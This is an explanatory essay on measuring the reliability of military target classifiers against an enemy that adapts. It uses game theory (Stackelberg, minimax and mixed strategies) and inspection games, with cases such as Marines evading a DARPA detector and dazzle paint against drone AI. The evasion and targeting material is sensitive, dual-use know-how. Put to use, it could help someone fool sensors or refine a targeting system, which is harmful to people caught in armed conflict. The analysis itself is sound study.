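# Military classifier reliability as the outcome of a game against an adaptive enemy

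## Why does an enemy change what a classifier's error rate means?

A military classifier is a program that sorts the objects it finds in sensor data, such as images from a drone's camera or a satellite's radar, into categories. Armed forces use classifiers because they collect far more imagery than their analysts can look at. For instance, the US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence and picks out possible targets, according to a March 2026 Air Force Times report by Katie Livingstone.

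Anyone who relies on such a program needs to know how often it is wrong, and the usual test is to run it on cases with known answers and count the mistakes. This works well for a program that tells wheat from barley in satellite images, since a field of barley looks the same whether or not anyone has built a barley detector. But an army that wants to hide a missile launcher can change the launcher's appearance once it has some idea of what the detector picks up.

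Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suggests a different way to define the error rate. The fielder, meaning the military that chooses, tests and deploys the classifier, commits to a program. The enemy, who decides what inputs the program receives, then responds in the way that suits it best. The error rate is how often the program errs given that response.

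### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A program might watch a road from above and sort vehicles into missile launchers and other traffic. Its engineers train it on thousands of labelled images, and it adjusts itself until its answers mostly match the labels. It learns to associate visual features with each category. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) lists shape, texture, markings and colour patterns among these features. If an army paints all its vehicles alike, the paint becomes part of the learned pattern.

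The program gives each new image a score, say between 0 and 1, for how strongly the vehicle resembles the launchers in its training images. Somebody then has to choose the decision threshold, which is the lowest score that counts as "launcher".

The program can miss a launcher, or it can raise a false alarm by labelling another vehicle, such as a bus or a lorry, a launcher. The miss rate is the share of launchers missed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles flagged. Suppose a test contains 1,000 launchers and 9,000 other vehicles, and the program misses 74 of the launchers and flags 270 of the others. Its miss rate is 7.4% and its false-alarm rate is 3%. The fielder could raise the threshold and perhaps cut the false alarms to 45, but some launchers with middling scores would then fall below it, and the misses might rise to 150. Because moving the threshold trades one kind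 of mistake for the other, a single figure for "accuracy" doesn't show how many of each kind the program makes.

It also doesn't show how much the results depend on the mix of vehicles. In that test, one vehicle in ten was a launcher. On a real road it might be one in a thousand, so 10,000 passing vehicles would include ten launchers. The program would find about nine of them, but it would also flag about 300 buses and lorries. Nearly all the alarms would then be false, even though neither rate has changed since the test.

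### A test score is an average

The miss rate is an average over the different ways launchers appear. A presentation is a way the enemy can make an object appear to the sensor. The invented figures below compare two candidate programs on the same 1,000 launchers.

| Presentation | Share of launchers in the test | Miss rate, model A | Miss rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked in the open | 70% | 2% | 8% |
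| Under netting | 25% | 12% | 12% |
| Boxed in to look like a freight lorry | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| Average over the test | | 7.4% | 9.6% |

Model A looks better because it is very good at the common case, and the case it handles poorly is too rare to affect the average much.

The random-sample error rate is an average of this kind, taken over test cases drawn from a fixed distribution that does not react to the classifier. With 1,000 launchers in the test, the true miss rate of model A on that distribution is probably within about 1.6 percentage points of the measured 7.4%, and with 10,000 launchers it is probably within about half a point. These margins apply only to launchers drawn from the same distribution. If the launchers in the field come in other proportions, or in presentations that the test left out, a larger test of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of a miss rate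 that no longer applies.

### Change that has nothing to do with the classifier

Conditions in the field can come to differ from those in the test without anyone trying to fool the classifier. Suppose launcher crews string up nets for shade in a hot summer, so that 45% of launchers are under netting and 50% are in the open. Model A's miss rate rises from 7.4% to 9.4%, and model B's from 9.6% to 10.4%. Engineers call this change in conditions distribution shift, or drift when it continues over time.

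A change in sensor and viewing angle can make a classifier far less accurate. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports a US Air Force experiment with a program for recognising missiles. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from a different sensor, looking almost straight down for several missiles, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, even though nobody had moved or painted a missile to fool it. Major General Daniel Simpson was worried less by the low accuracy than by the program's confidence, which was 90%. A military using such a classifier therefore can't rely on a drop in confidence to show that field conditions no longer match the test.

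Weather also changes a classifier's error rate. Livingstone's report for Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures describe an older version of Maven, so they are a poor guide to its present accuracy, but the size of the drop shows that a commander can't rely on an overall average to predict how well a classifier will work in fog.

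The remedies for this sort of change are well understood, though expensive. Whoever fields the classifier can collect images in fog and from overhead, retrain the classifier on them, and report a separate error rate for each condition. Fog does not thicken in response to improvements in the classifier.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This case is harder to place because the enemy's camouflage may not be a response to the classifier. Soldiers hid vehicles from human observers long before anyone automated the search. If they would hang the same nets whatever program the drones carried, camouflage is a fixed feature of the battlefield, and a test with enough netted vehicles would give an accurate error rate. The problem this section describes arises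 when the enemy would have acted differently if the fielder had chosen a different system.

### Change that depends on the classifier

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, describes such a case in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) retells it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a detector to warn a squad when people approached. To supply training data, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of it. On the seventh day Phil Root, a DARPA official, made it a contest that any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected. Eight Marines tried, and the detector caught none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front as cover.

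If the engineers had tested the detector on footage set aside from the first six days, it would probably have scored well, because that footage showed people walking, which the detector had learned to recognize. On the seventh day the Marines had a reason to look for things the footage had left out, and they found several in about a day.

This was one trial with eight people, and the account comes from the official who ran it. Scharre also said that the result was no guide to what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved a great deal since, so the trial doesn't show that cardboard boxes defeat modern systems. The more lasting lesson comes from how the contest differed from an ordinary test. AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons* describes another experiment in the same DARPA programme, Squad X, in which drone software tried to identify Marines in various environments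 and in various camouflage uniforms, some of which worked well. An experiment like that can include many varied and difficult conditions, but its error rate is still an average over a list of them, and no enemy gets to pick the worst condition on the list or add a new one.

Scharre calls what happened to the detector distributional shift. The term also fits Simpson's missiles, since in both cases the program met inputs unlike its training data. But the two cases have different causes, and the cause determines whether the usual remedies work. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) makes this point about methods for drifting data, which keep a classifier current as the world changes. These methods allow the process that generates the data to change over time, but they do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself".

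That phrase is worth unpacking. If the weather turns in November, the fielder can retrain on November's images, and the retraining has no effect on the weather. Now suppose that the enemy has started boxing in its launchers because model A misses boxed-in launchers. The fielder collects images of boxes and retrains. The new model recognises boxes, and by doing so it removes the enemy's reason for using them. The enemy turns to something else, and the images that the fielder has just paid for describe a habit that the retraining itself brought to an end. Dalvi and colleagues had watched this happen with junk email, where each repair to a filter set off a new trick, and they named the camouflage of targets against aerial surveillance as another instance. (Their own experiments, on spam, come later.)

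In late May 2026, photographs began to appear of Russian army trucks in Ukraine painted with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls. A Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. The choice of pattern supports that reading. As Newdick (2026) points out in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, a person can spot a striped truck much more easily than a plain green one, so the stripes make sense only where the crew expects a machine to be looking. If a truck looks odd enough, it may score below the drone's threshold for attack.

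Todd Humphreys, who works on AI and navigation at the University of Texas, expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. In Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he says the Ukrainians retrain on thousands of images of painted vehicles, the Russians change the paint, "and the cycle starts again". Ukrainian developers seem to have planned for this. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, they favour small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can retrain these quickly. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described the problem with slow retraining after Russia laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. If it takes six months to teach a model about tyres, Moore said in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About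 Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), the other side can put something else on top the next day.

Newdick leaves open whether the stripes work, and notes that they may affect infrared sensors less than ordinary cameras. Human operators still fly the drones, according to Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), so a fooled classifier matters less for now. The striped trucks are therefore decent evidence that armies respond to classifiers, but very little evidence of how much the response raises the miss rate.

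There is a serious argument that researchers have exaggerated the danger. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study, examined attacks specially designed to hide objects from AI and found many of them infeasible in the field because they require too much knowledge of the target system or impractical access to it. This is a good reason to discount laboratory demonstrations in which the attacker knows everything about the model, but a weaker reason to trust an error rate measured on a random sample. The study also found that older techniques are often cheaper and more effective than the specialised attacks. An enemy who chooses one of these because it works against a particular classifier is still responding to that classifier, and can do so without access to its code, as the Marines did.

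### Players, moves and payoffs

Game theory has a small vocabulary for such situations. The players are the parties whose choices affect the result, here the fielder and the enemy. A move is one of the options open to a player. The fielder's moves are the classifiers it could deploy, each with its threshold, and the enemy's moves are the presentations it could adopt. These include decoys as well as disguises, since an enemy can also cause false alarms. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes unarmed Russian drones that carry a lens to make them look on radar like armed ones. (Maurin, who runs a company that develops decoys, is careful to call their effect on automated classifiers a proposal and not something yet observed.)

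A payoff is the net value to a player of a given combination of moves. For the enemy, it might be the chance that a launcher survives, minus the effort of disguising it. A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against what it believes the other player is doing. Stripes may be a good response to a drone whose training images contained none, but they would be about the worst paint available against a drone trained to detect them, which Newdick suggests is possible. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like that, so the stripes would identify the launcher.

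If the enemy cares only about escaping notice, can box in every launcher without any drawback, and knows which model it faces, its best response to either model in the table is to box in all of them. Model A then misses 60% of launchers and model B misses 20%, so whoever fielded model A for its better test score misses three times as many launchers as they would have with model B. But if a boxed-in launcher takes an hour to uncover before it can fire, and the enemy can't spare the hour, its best response may be to use netting instead. Both models miss 12% of launchers under netting, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

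## What does it mean to call reliability the value of a game?

In the launcher example, each model's miss rate depended on the presentation, which the enemy chose. To get a definite error rate, the fielder has to list the models it could deploy, the presentations the enemy could adopt, and each model's failure rate against each presentation.

Let *F* be the set of models and *A* the set of presentations (*A* is unrelated to model A). For any model f in *F* and presentation a in *A*, e(f,a) is the model's miss rate when the enemy presents its launchers in way a.

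Comparing miss rates is fair only if the models raise false alarms equally often, since a model that flags every vehicle misses no launchers. Leaving decoys aside, suppose the fielder has set each threshold so that both models flag 3% of vehicles that aren't launchers. The figures below are invented, like the earlier ones, but model B now does badly on netted launchers.

| Presentation | Share of test cases, q(a) | Miss rate, model A | Miss rate, model B |
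|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 80% | 2% | 5% |
| Netted | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Disguised as a freight lorry | 5% | 60% | 20% |

### Several error rates from one table

In symbols, the random-sample error rate is the sum over a of q(a) × e(f,a).

- Model A: 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 6.1%
- Model B: 0.80 × 5% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.05 × 20% = 11%

On this measure model A is clearly better.

Now suppose that the enemy learns which model the drones carry, can use any of the three presentations at no cost, and wants only to have its launchers missed. Against model A it disguises every launcher, and the model misses 60%. Against model B it nets every launcher, and the model misses 40%. These are the models' worst-case error rates, max over a of e(f,a). A fielder who sees this coming picks the model with the lower worst case:

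min over f of max over a of e(f,a) = min(60%, 40%) = 40%

So the fielder deploys model B, which did worse in the test.

This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before choosing. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) applies the same definition to neural networks. The classifier is the leader, and the follower is an attacker who may alter each image within a fixed limit. The paper proves that, among networks of a given width and depth whose parameters stay within fixed bounds, at least one has the lowest worst case. This needed proof because there are infinitely many such networks, so it isn't obvious that a lowest worst case exists.

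The test frequencies q(a) no longer appear in the calculation. If 99% of the test launchers had been bare, the answer would still be 40%, because the frequencies describe how crews behaved in the past and the enemy can behave differently. The 40% is more a ceiling than a forecast. If the table is right and complete, the enemy cannot make model B miss more than 40% of launchers, and a lazy or ill-informed enemy will cause fewer misses.

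### What changes if the enemy has to move first

Suppose instead that the enemy must fit out all its launchers in one way and can't change them for a year, while the fielder can look at them and then choose a model. Against bare launchers the fielder would use model A and miss 2%. Against netted ones it would use model A again and miss 10%, and against disguised ones it would switch to model B and miss 20%. The enemy's best option is therefore to disguise them:

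max over a of min over f of e(f,a) = max(2%, 10%, 20%) = 20%

The models and their miss rates have not changed, but the error rate has halved because the fielder now accounts for the enemy's move when choosing.

Moving second can never hurt in a game like this. For any model f′ and any presentation a′, the lowest miss rate the fielder could get against a′ is at most e(f′,a′), since f′ is one of the fielder's options. The highest miss rate the enemy could get against f′ is at least e(f′,a′), since a′ is one of the enemy's options. This holds for every pair, so the max–min figure can't exceed the min–max figure. Karlin and Peres (2015) point out in *Game Theory, Alive* that the two figures usually differ when neither side uses chance.

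### Drawing the model in secret

The fielder might also own both models and use a mixed strategy, choosing between them by a random draw whose result the enemy can't see. Let p be the probability of drawing model A. The expected miss rate then depends on the presentation as follows.

- Bare: 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p
- Netted: 10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p
- Disguised: 60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p

The enemy has no reason to leave a launcher bare, because netting it gives a higher miss rate against both models. (In game theory, netting "dominates" leaving it bare.) That leaves netting and disguise. As p rises, netting works less well for the enemy and disguise works better, and the enemy will use whichever has the higher miss rate. The fielder wants that higher figure to be as low as possible, which happens where the two are equal:

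40 − 30p = 20 + 40p, so p = 2/7, and the miss rate is 40% − 30% × 2/7 ≈ 31.4%

The enemy would do better than 31.4% against any other p, by netting its launchers if p were smaller and by disguising them if p were larger. Randomizing does not help if the odds are wrong. A fielder who tossed a coin would miss 40% of disguised launchers, which is no improvement on deploying model B openly.

The enemy can randomise too. If it nets each launcher with probability 4/7 and disguises it with probability 3/7, model A misses 4/7 × 10% + 3/7 × 60% ≈ 31.4% of launchers, and model B misses 4/7 × 40% + 3/7 × 20% ≈ 31.4%. The fielder then can't get the miss rate below 31.4%, whichever model it draws, and the enemy can't raise it above 31.4% if the fielder draws model A with probability 2/7. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, so the two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

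The three figures fall in the order 20% ≤ 31.4% ≤ 40%, and the same order would hold with other numbers. A fielder who may draw a model at random can still deploy model B every time, so having that option can't leave it worse off than 40%. An enemy who may randomise can still disguise every launcher, so the enemy can't end up below 20%. Gao and colleagues proved the same ordering for neural networks trained on a finite set of images, and gave a two-by-two game in which all three figures differ.

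The fielder has to hide only the result of the draw. The enemy can know that the probability is 2/7, because at that probability netting and disguise work equally well for it. *Application and Value of Deception*, a book chapter on military games, illustrates this with an air strike in which an attacker picks one of two targets and a defender divides three defensive units between them. Always striking the same target is unsafe because a defender who guesses it will put all three units there, but striking either target with equal probability is safe even if the defender discovers the policy. A fielder might not be able to keep its draw hidden after losing a few drones to the enemy.

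### When the order of moves stops mattering

The launcher game is zero-sum because each additional missed launcher helps the enemy exactly as much as it hurts the fielder. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem: in any two-player zero-sum game where each side has a finite number of moves, the max–min and min–max figures are equal if both sides may use mixed strategies. This common figure is the value of the game.

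The value of the launcher game is 31.4%, whether the fielder announces its odds of 2/7 and lets the enemy respond or the enemy announces its odds of 4/7 and lets the fielder respond. Going first is a disadvantage only for a player who has to reveal a single definite move.

Karlin and Peres give a game whose value is a bomber's hit rate. A submarine occupies two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid, and a bomber that can't see it drops one bomb. The submarine has twelve possible positions. If the captain chose among them with equal probability, the bomber's best target would be the centre square, which four of the positions cover, and it would hit a third of the time. But a captain who expected this would avoid the centre, and the bomber would never hit. The bomber's best strategy is to pick one of the four squares in the middle of a side at random, which guarantees a hit rate of one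 in four. The captain can hold the bomber to that rate by choosing at random among the eight positions that avoid the centre. The value of the game is therefore 25%. The 33% is a random-sample figure, which assumes that the captain ignores where the bomber is likely to aim.

The order of moves sometimes makes no difference, even without random draws. In the earlier launcher example, boxing in is the enemy's best response to both models, and model B is the fielder's best response to boxing in, so the figure is 20% whoever moves first. Game theorists call such a pair of moves a saddle point. The new table has none, because the two models fail on different presentations and each side would rather move second.

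How much the order matters with real classifiers is an empirical question. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) measured nine attacks across 181 image classifiers. The attacks make small changes to a picture. Because the attacker can't inspect the target classifier, it works out the changes on a stand-in and hopes they also work on the target. The defender chooses between an ordinary classifier and one hardened against such attacks, and the attacker chooses between an ordinary and a hardened stand-in. The targets' average error rates under one of the attacks on ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, were as follows.

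| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stand-in | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened stand-in | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who openly commits to one type of classifier should choose a hardened one, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. If the defender can keep the choice secret, they should use an ordinary classifier about 21.5% of the time, which lowers the error rate to 36.07%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, the same attack produced a saddle point, so secrecy gained nothing. Across nine attacks and both collections, secrecy lowered the error rate in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points.

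In the launcher example, secrecy is worth 8.6 points to the fielder. The gap is large because the invented figures make each model weak where the other is strong. In most of Fenaux and colleagues' games, by contrast, the hardened classifier was the better choice nearly all the time. A secret draw is unlikely to help a fielder much unless its models have quite different weaknesses.

Von Neumann's theorem assumes finite lists of moves, but a network or a paint scheme can be adjusted in endless ways. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a game with infinitely many classifiers and attacks. They proved that no pair of moves is stable if neither side randomises and the attacker incurs even a small penalty for altering images, and that for any single classifier there is a random mixture with a better worst-case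 guarantee. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a mixture got 55% of pictures right under a strong attack, compared with 42% for a standard defence. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, showed that the max–min and min–max figures coincide in the game they studied once both sides randomise, so a game can have a definite value even when nobody could list all its moves.

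### When the enemy's gain is not the fielder's loss

Strictly, the word "value" applies only to zero-sum games, and this game may not be zero-sum, because the enemy may care about the labour a disguise takes or about something other than being missed. Let u(f,a) be the enemy's payoff when it uses presentation a against model f. The enemy picks the presentation a*(f) that maximizes u(f,a), and the fielder chooses the model f that minimizes the resulting miss rate, e(f,a*(f)). If the enemy's payoff is the miss rate, this is the min–max formula again. Whether or not the game is zero-sum, the result is called the equilibrium error rate.

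For any given model, this rate can't exceed the worst case, since a*(f) is one of the presentations over which the worst case is taken, but it may be far lower. According to *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024), this is why Brückner and Scheffer, who studied such games earlier, thought zero-sum models were often too pessimistic. Their example was a fraudster, who wants money and gains nothing from a spam filter's mistakes in themselves.

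When the game is not zero-sum, minimising the enemy's payoff may also be the wrong aim. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) notes that a network defender's best commitment need not minimise the attacker's payoff. A fielder might do better by leaving the enemy an attractive option that does the fielder little harm.

The definition is still incomplete, because the enemy may have several best responses. In a zero-sum game this is harmless, since presentations that are equally good for the enemy are equally bad for the fielder. In other games, which best response the enemy chooses can determine which model the fielder should deploy. Suppose the enemy prefers netting against model B but is indifferent between netting and disguise against model A, because disguise hides a launcher better but slows its crew down. Model B then misses 40% of launchers, while model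 A misses 10% if the enemy chooses netting and 60% if it chooses disguise.

An optimistic definition assumes the enemy breaks ties in the fielder's favour, which makes model A the better choice at 10%, while a pessimistic one assumes it breaks them against the fielder, which makes model B the better choice at 40%. Let BR(f) be the set of the enemy's best responses to f. The optimistic figure is then min over f of min over a in BR(f) of e(f,a), and the pessimistic figure is min over f of max over a in BR(f) of e(f,a).

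According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), optimism about how the enemy breaks ties underlies the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the most widely used solution to Stackelberg games. This optimism is justified because a leader can often break the tie itself by changing its mixed strategy very slightly. In the example, the fielder could announce that it will use model B 1% of the time. Netting is strictly better for the enemy against model B, so it is now slightly better overall, and the enemy chooses it. The miss rate is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 40% = 10.3%, very close to the optimistic figure.

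*Pure or Unstable* (2026) sets out a general result by von Stengel and Zamir. In most games, a leader who may randomise can get as close as it likes to the optimistic payoff, even if the follower breaks ties against the leader. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) explains that exceptions can arise when no leader strategy makes the follower strictly prefer the response the leader wants.

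This is sound mathematics, but a fielder should be slow to rely on it, because the fielder has to be able to randomise, and the enemy has to know the odds and care about a difference of 1%. The fielder also has only a rough idea of the enemy's payoffs, so two presentations with similar estimated payoffs are tied in practice. Benfield and colleagues use the pessimistic definition because an attacker has no reason to cooperate. They also prove that ties can occur in their model of spam, but the proof is weaker support for pessimism than it looks, because the tied choices produce identical data and so harm the classifier equally. The case for pessimism rests on the enemy's hostility and the fielder's rough knowledge of its payoffs. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) calls intermediate definitions more realistic than either extreme. A fielder can compute both extremes,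 and if they favour the same model, the way ties are broken doesn't affect the choice.

### A presentation that nobody listed

The statement "Model B misses 40% of launchers" is incomplete. The figure applies at a 3% false-alarm rate, against an enemy who sees the model, wants only to have its launchers missed, and can leave them bare, net them or disguise them without penalty. The same model may have a different miss rate if the available moves or the payoffs change.

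Suppose the enemy can also cover its launchers with farm tarpaulins, which the fielder never thought to test, and that model A misses 30% of covered launchers and model B misses 70%. The fielder deployed model B expecting it to miss at most 40%. Model A would have been the better choice, because its worst case is still 60%. The secret draw also does worse than expected. If it selects model A with probability 2/7, the miss rate for covered launchers is 58.6%, not 31.4%. If the other figures in the table are correct, leaving out a presentation can make the worst case look too low but never too high, because the enemy can always ignore an extra option.

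Fenaux and colleagues found this kind of omission in earlier studies, which had tested hardened classifiers only against attackers who used ordinary stand-ins. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging such attack raised the hardened classifiers' average error rate by 4.61 percentage points. When the attacker could use a hardened stand-in, the increase was 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. Hardened models were free to download, so this option was readily available to attackers.

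A fielder can't protect itself by listing every imaginable presentation, because including an option the enemy doesn't have can also lead to the wrong choice. If the enemy had no tarpaulins or other means of disguising a launcher as a lorry, model A would never miss more than 10%. A fielder that chose model B for fear of the disguise would then miss 40% of netted launchers, four times as many as it needed to.

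## Where has detection been treated as a game before?

Arms-control researchers dealt with manipulated samples long before neural networks became a concern. A treaty inspector might check a few items from an assembly line, or a few of the tremors that could be nuclear tests. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that a violator could tamper with the whole population from which the inspector draws the sample, and so treated the choice of sample as a game. Inspection games of this kind are the closest precedent for a classifier that faces an enemy. The inspector corresponds to the classifier's fielder, and the inspected party, or inspectee, to the enemy.

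### Spreading a few inspections over time

In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer visits than there are time periods. The inspectee can count the visits and may violate the treaty once. Suppose there are three periods and one visit. The inspectee gains 1 point for an undetected violation and loses 1 point for a detected one, and the game is zero-sum.

If the inspector chooses among the three periods with equal odds, the inspectee can wait for the visit and violate afterwards. This works unless the visit comes in the last period, so the inspectee earns 2/3 of a point on average and never gets caught. The general solution in von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the first two periods a probability of 1/4 each and the last a probability of 1/2. Waiting then succeeds only half the time, so it earns 1/2 on average. Violating at once also earns 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and no other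 plan earns more.

In Michael Maschler's 1966 version of the game, a detected violation is bad for the inspector too, because it means the inspections failed to deter. The inspector can also announce the odds of a visit in advance and commit to them. The inspectee then behaves legally as long as a visit is still to come. If a detected violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, von Stengel's formulas give the inspector an average loss of 0.8 in the three-period example without the announcement and 0.5 with it, although the odds of a visit are the same.

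The difference comes from the inspectee's behavior. If the two sides choose simultaneously, an inspectee who always behaved while a visit was pending would give the inspector a reason to save the visit for later, so in equilibrium the inspectee sometimes gambles. A binding announcement prevents the inspector from saving the visit in response. The inspectee still does equally well by gambling or waiting at these odds, but the inspector can make waiting strictly better by shifting the odds slightly, as the fielder did earlier by using model B 1% of the time.

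### Why the detection probability is the value of a game

These early models paid little attention to measurement error. According to *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), that changed after 1968, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons turned attention to material accountancy. An inspector takes a plant's opening stock of, say, plutonium, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the closing stock. The two figures will differ even if no material has been diverted, because every measurement is slightly off. The inspector therefore raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds a threshold, which trades misses against false alarms as a classifier's threshold does.

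With a single accounting period, this is an ordinary statistics problem. Suppose a bomb takes 8 kg, and the measurement error in the gap follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 4 kg. For a false-alarm probability of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 × 4 ≈ 6.6 kg. The probability of detecting an 8 kg theft is Φ(8/4 − 1.645) ≈ 64%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the inspector tolerates only 1% false alarms, the probability of detection falls to 37%.

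Over several periods, the plant's operator can split the theft in many ways, each producing a different pattern of gaps, so the inspector no longer has a single alternative hypothesis to test for. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) handles this by separating how to steal from whether to steal. It sets up an auxiliary game in which the inspector picks any statistical test whose false-alarm probability is at most α, and the operator picks any schedule of thefts that adds up to the full amount. The inspector's payoff is the probability of detection.

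The full game is not zero-sum, since both sides dislike false alarms and the inspector would rather deter a theft than catch one. But suppose the operator has already decided to steal and α is fixed. Let β be the probability of a miss. An undetected theft is worth 1 to the operator and −1 to the inspector, while a detected one costs the operator b and the inspector a, with b positive and a between 0 and 1. Their expected payoffs are:

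- Operator: β − b(1 − β)
- Inspector: −β − a(1 − β)

Whatever the values of a and b, the operator's payoff rises with β and the inspector's falls. Because the two sides disagree only about β, their conflict can be treated as an auxiliary game over β alone. The inspector chooses the test that minimises the highest β any schedule can achieve. One minus that figure is the detection probability at equilibrium, which is therefore the value of the auxiliary game.

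If the errors are normal, the inspector's best test adds up the gaps from all the periods and ignores the stocktakings in between. It detects every schedule with the same probability, because only the total matters. The operator has a schedule against which no other test with the same α does better. When there are two periods with equally precise measurements, the operator following that schedule takes half the material in each. If the standard deviation of the two-period total is 4 kg, the value is again 64%. If the inspector tested only the first period's gap, the operator could steal everything in the second, and the alarm would sound only 5% of the time, by chance.

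Statisticians had already designed tests for the hardest case. In 1965 Peter Huber studied how to tell two distributions apart when each is only approximately known, so that a small share of the observations could come from anywhere. Huber found the two distributions within that allowance that are hardest to distinguish, called the least favourable pair, and showed that the best test for this pair also gives the best guarantee for all the others. The test caps how much any single observation can count. Its guarantee depends on the corrupted share being small, so it offers little protection against an enemy who can disguise every launcher.

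### An inspector who announces the test

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe inspection as a natural fit for leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, note that in practice, under various international safeguards systems, inspectees are already told what procedure to expect.

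*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the condition under which inspection deters violations. Suppose the inspectee gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one, and there are no false alarms. The inspectee then complies if the probability of a miss is below b/(b + d). If the penalty is three times the gain, this limit is 75%, so inspection can deter all violations even if it would miss nearly three in four.

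False alarms complicate this because they hurt both sides. If the inspectee always complies, verification can only produce false alarms, so the inspector would prefer to stop verifying, and then the inspectee would prefer to violate. In Avenhaus's solution, the inspector verifies every time and credibly announces the false-alarm probability. The inspector chooses the lowest probability at which complying is as good for the inspectee as violating, and in equilibrium the inspectee complies.

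A military that fields a detector might similarly hope to make road movement so risky that the enemy leaves its launchers in their sheds. Even a detector with a high miss rate would then miss no launchers, because none would drive past it. But an inspectee can always obey the treaty and lose little by doing so, while an army at war may have no comparable option. If it must move its launchers, it will present them in whatever way gives them the best chance of getting past the detector.

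Real violators may also not behave as the equations predict. Avenhaus applies a similar model to ticket checks on Munich's public transport and finds that fines should exactly cover the cost of the checks. Inspectors were checking passengers at about the model's optimal rate, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors and get away before the check, whereas the model assumes they cannot see a check coming.

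### When a signal is too easy to fake

In military deception, unlike nuclear inspection, the opponent often controls what the instruments show. *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information* (Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak, 2000) studies this in the air-strike game from the previous section, with its two targets and three defensive units, but lets the attacker look first. The attacker corresponds to the fielder because it relies on a sensor, and the defender controls what that sensor detects. The defender can hide its units, or it can leave one exposed at the weaker target to try to divert the strike to the stronger one.

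Hespanha and colleagues first let the attacker see exactly what the defender chooses to reveal. The value of the game is the same as with no sensor. The attacker can ignore the sensor and toss a coin, and the defender gains nothing by revealing a unit.

In a more realistic version, the sensor spots each hidden unit with probability q and each exposed unit with a higher probability p. If two hidden units are at one target, the sensor detects at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². If this is at least p, the probability of spotting a single exposed unit at the other target, the attacker should strike where the sensor finds nothing.

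Suppose q is 40%, so that 2q − q² is 64%, and suppose the attacker loses 0, 0.4, 0.8 or 1 when a strike meets zero, one, two or three units. Without a sensor, the attacker's expected loss is 0.6. If the sensor spots exposed units 50% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.572. If it spots them 90% of the time, the expected loss returns to 0.6, the same as with no sensor, because the bait is now so conspicuous that the defender can cancel out whatever the sensor reveals.

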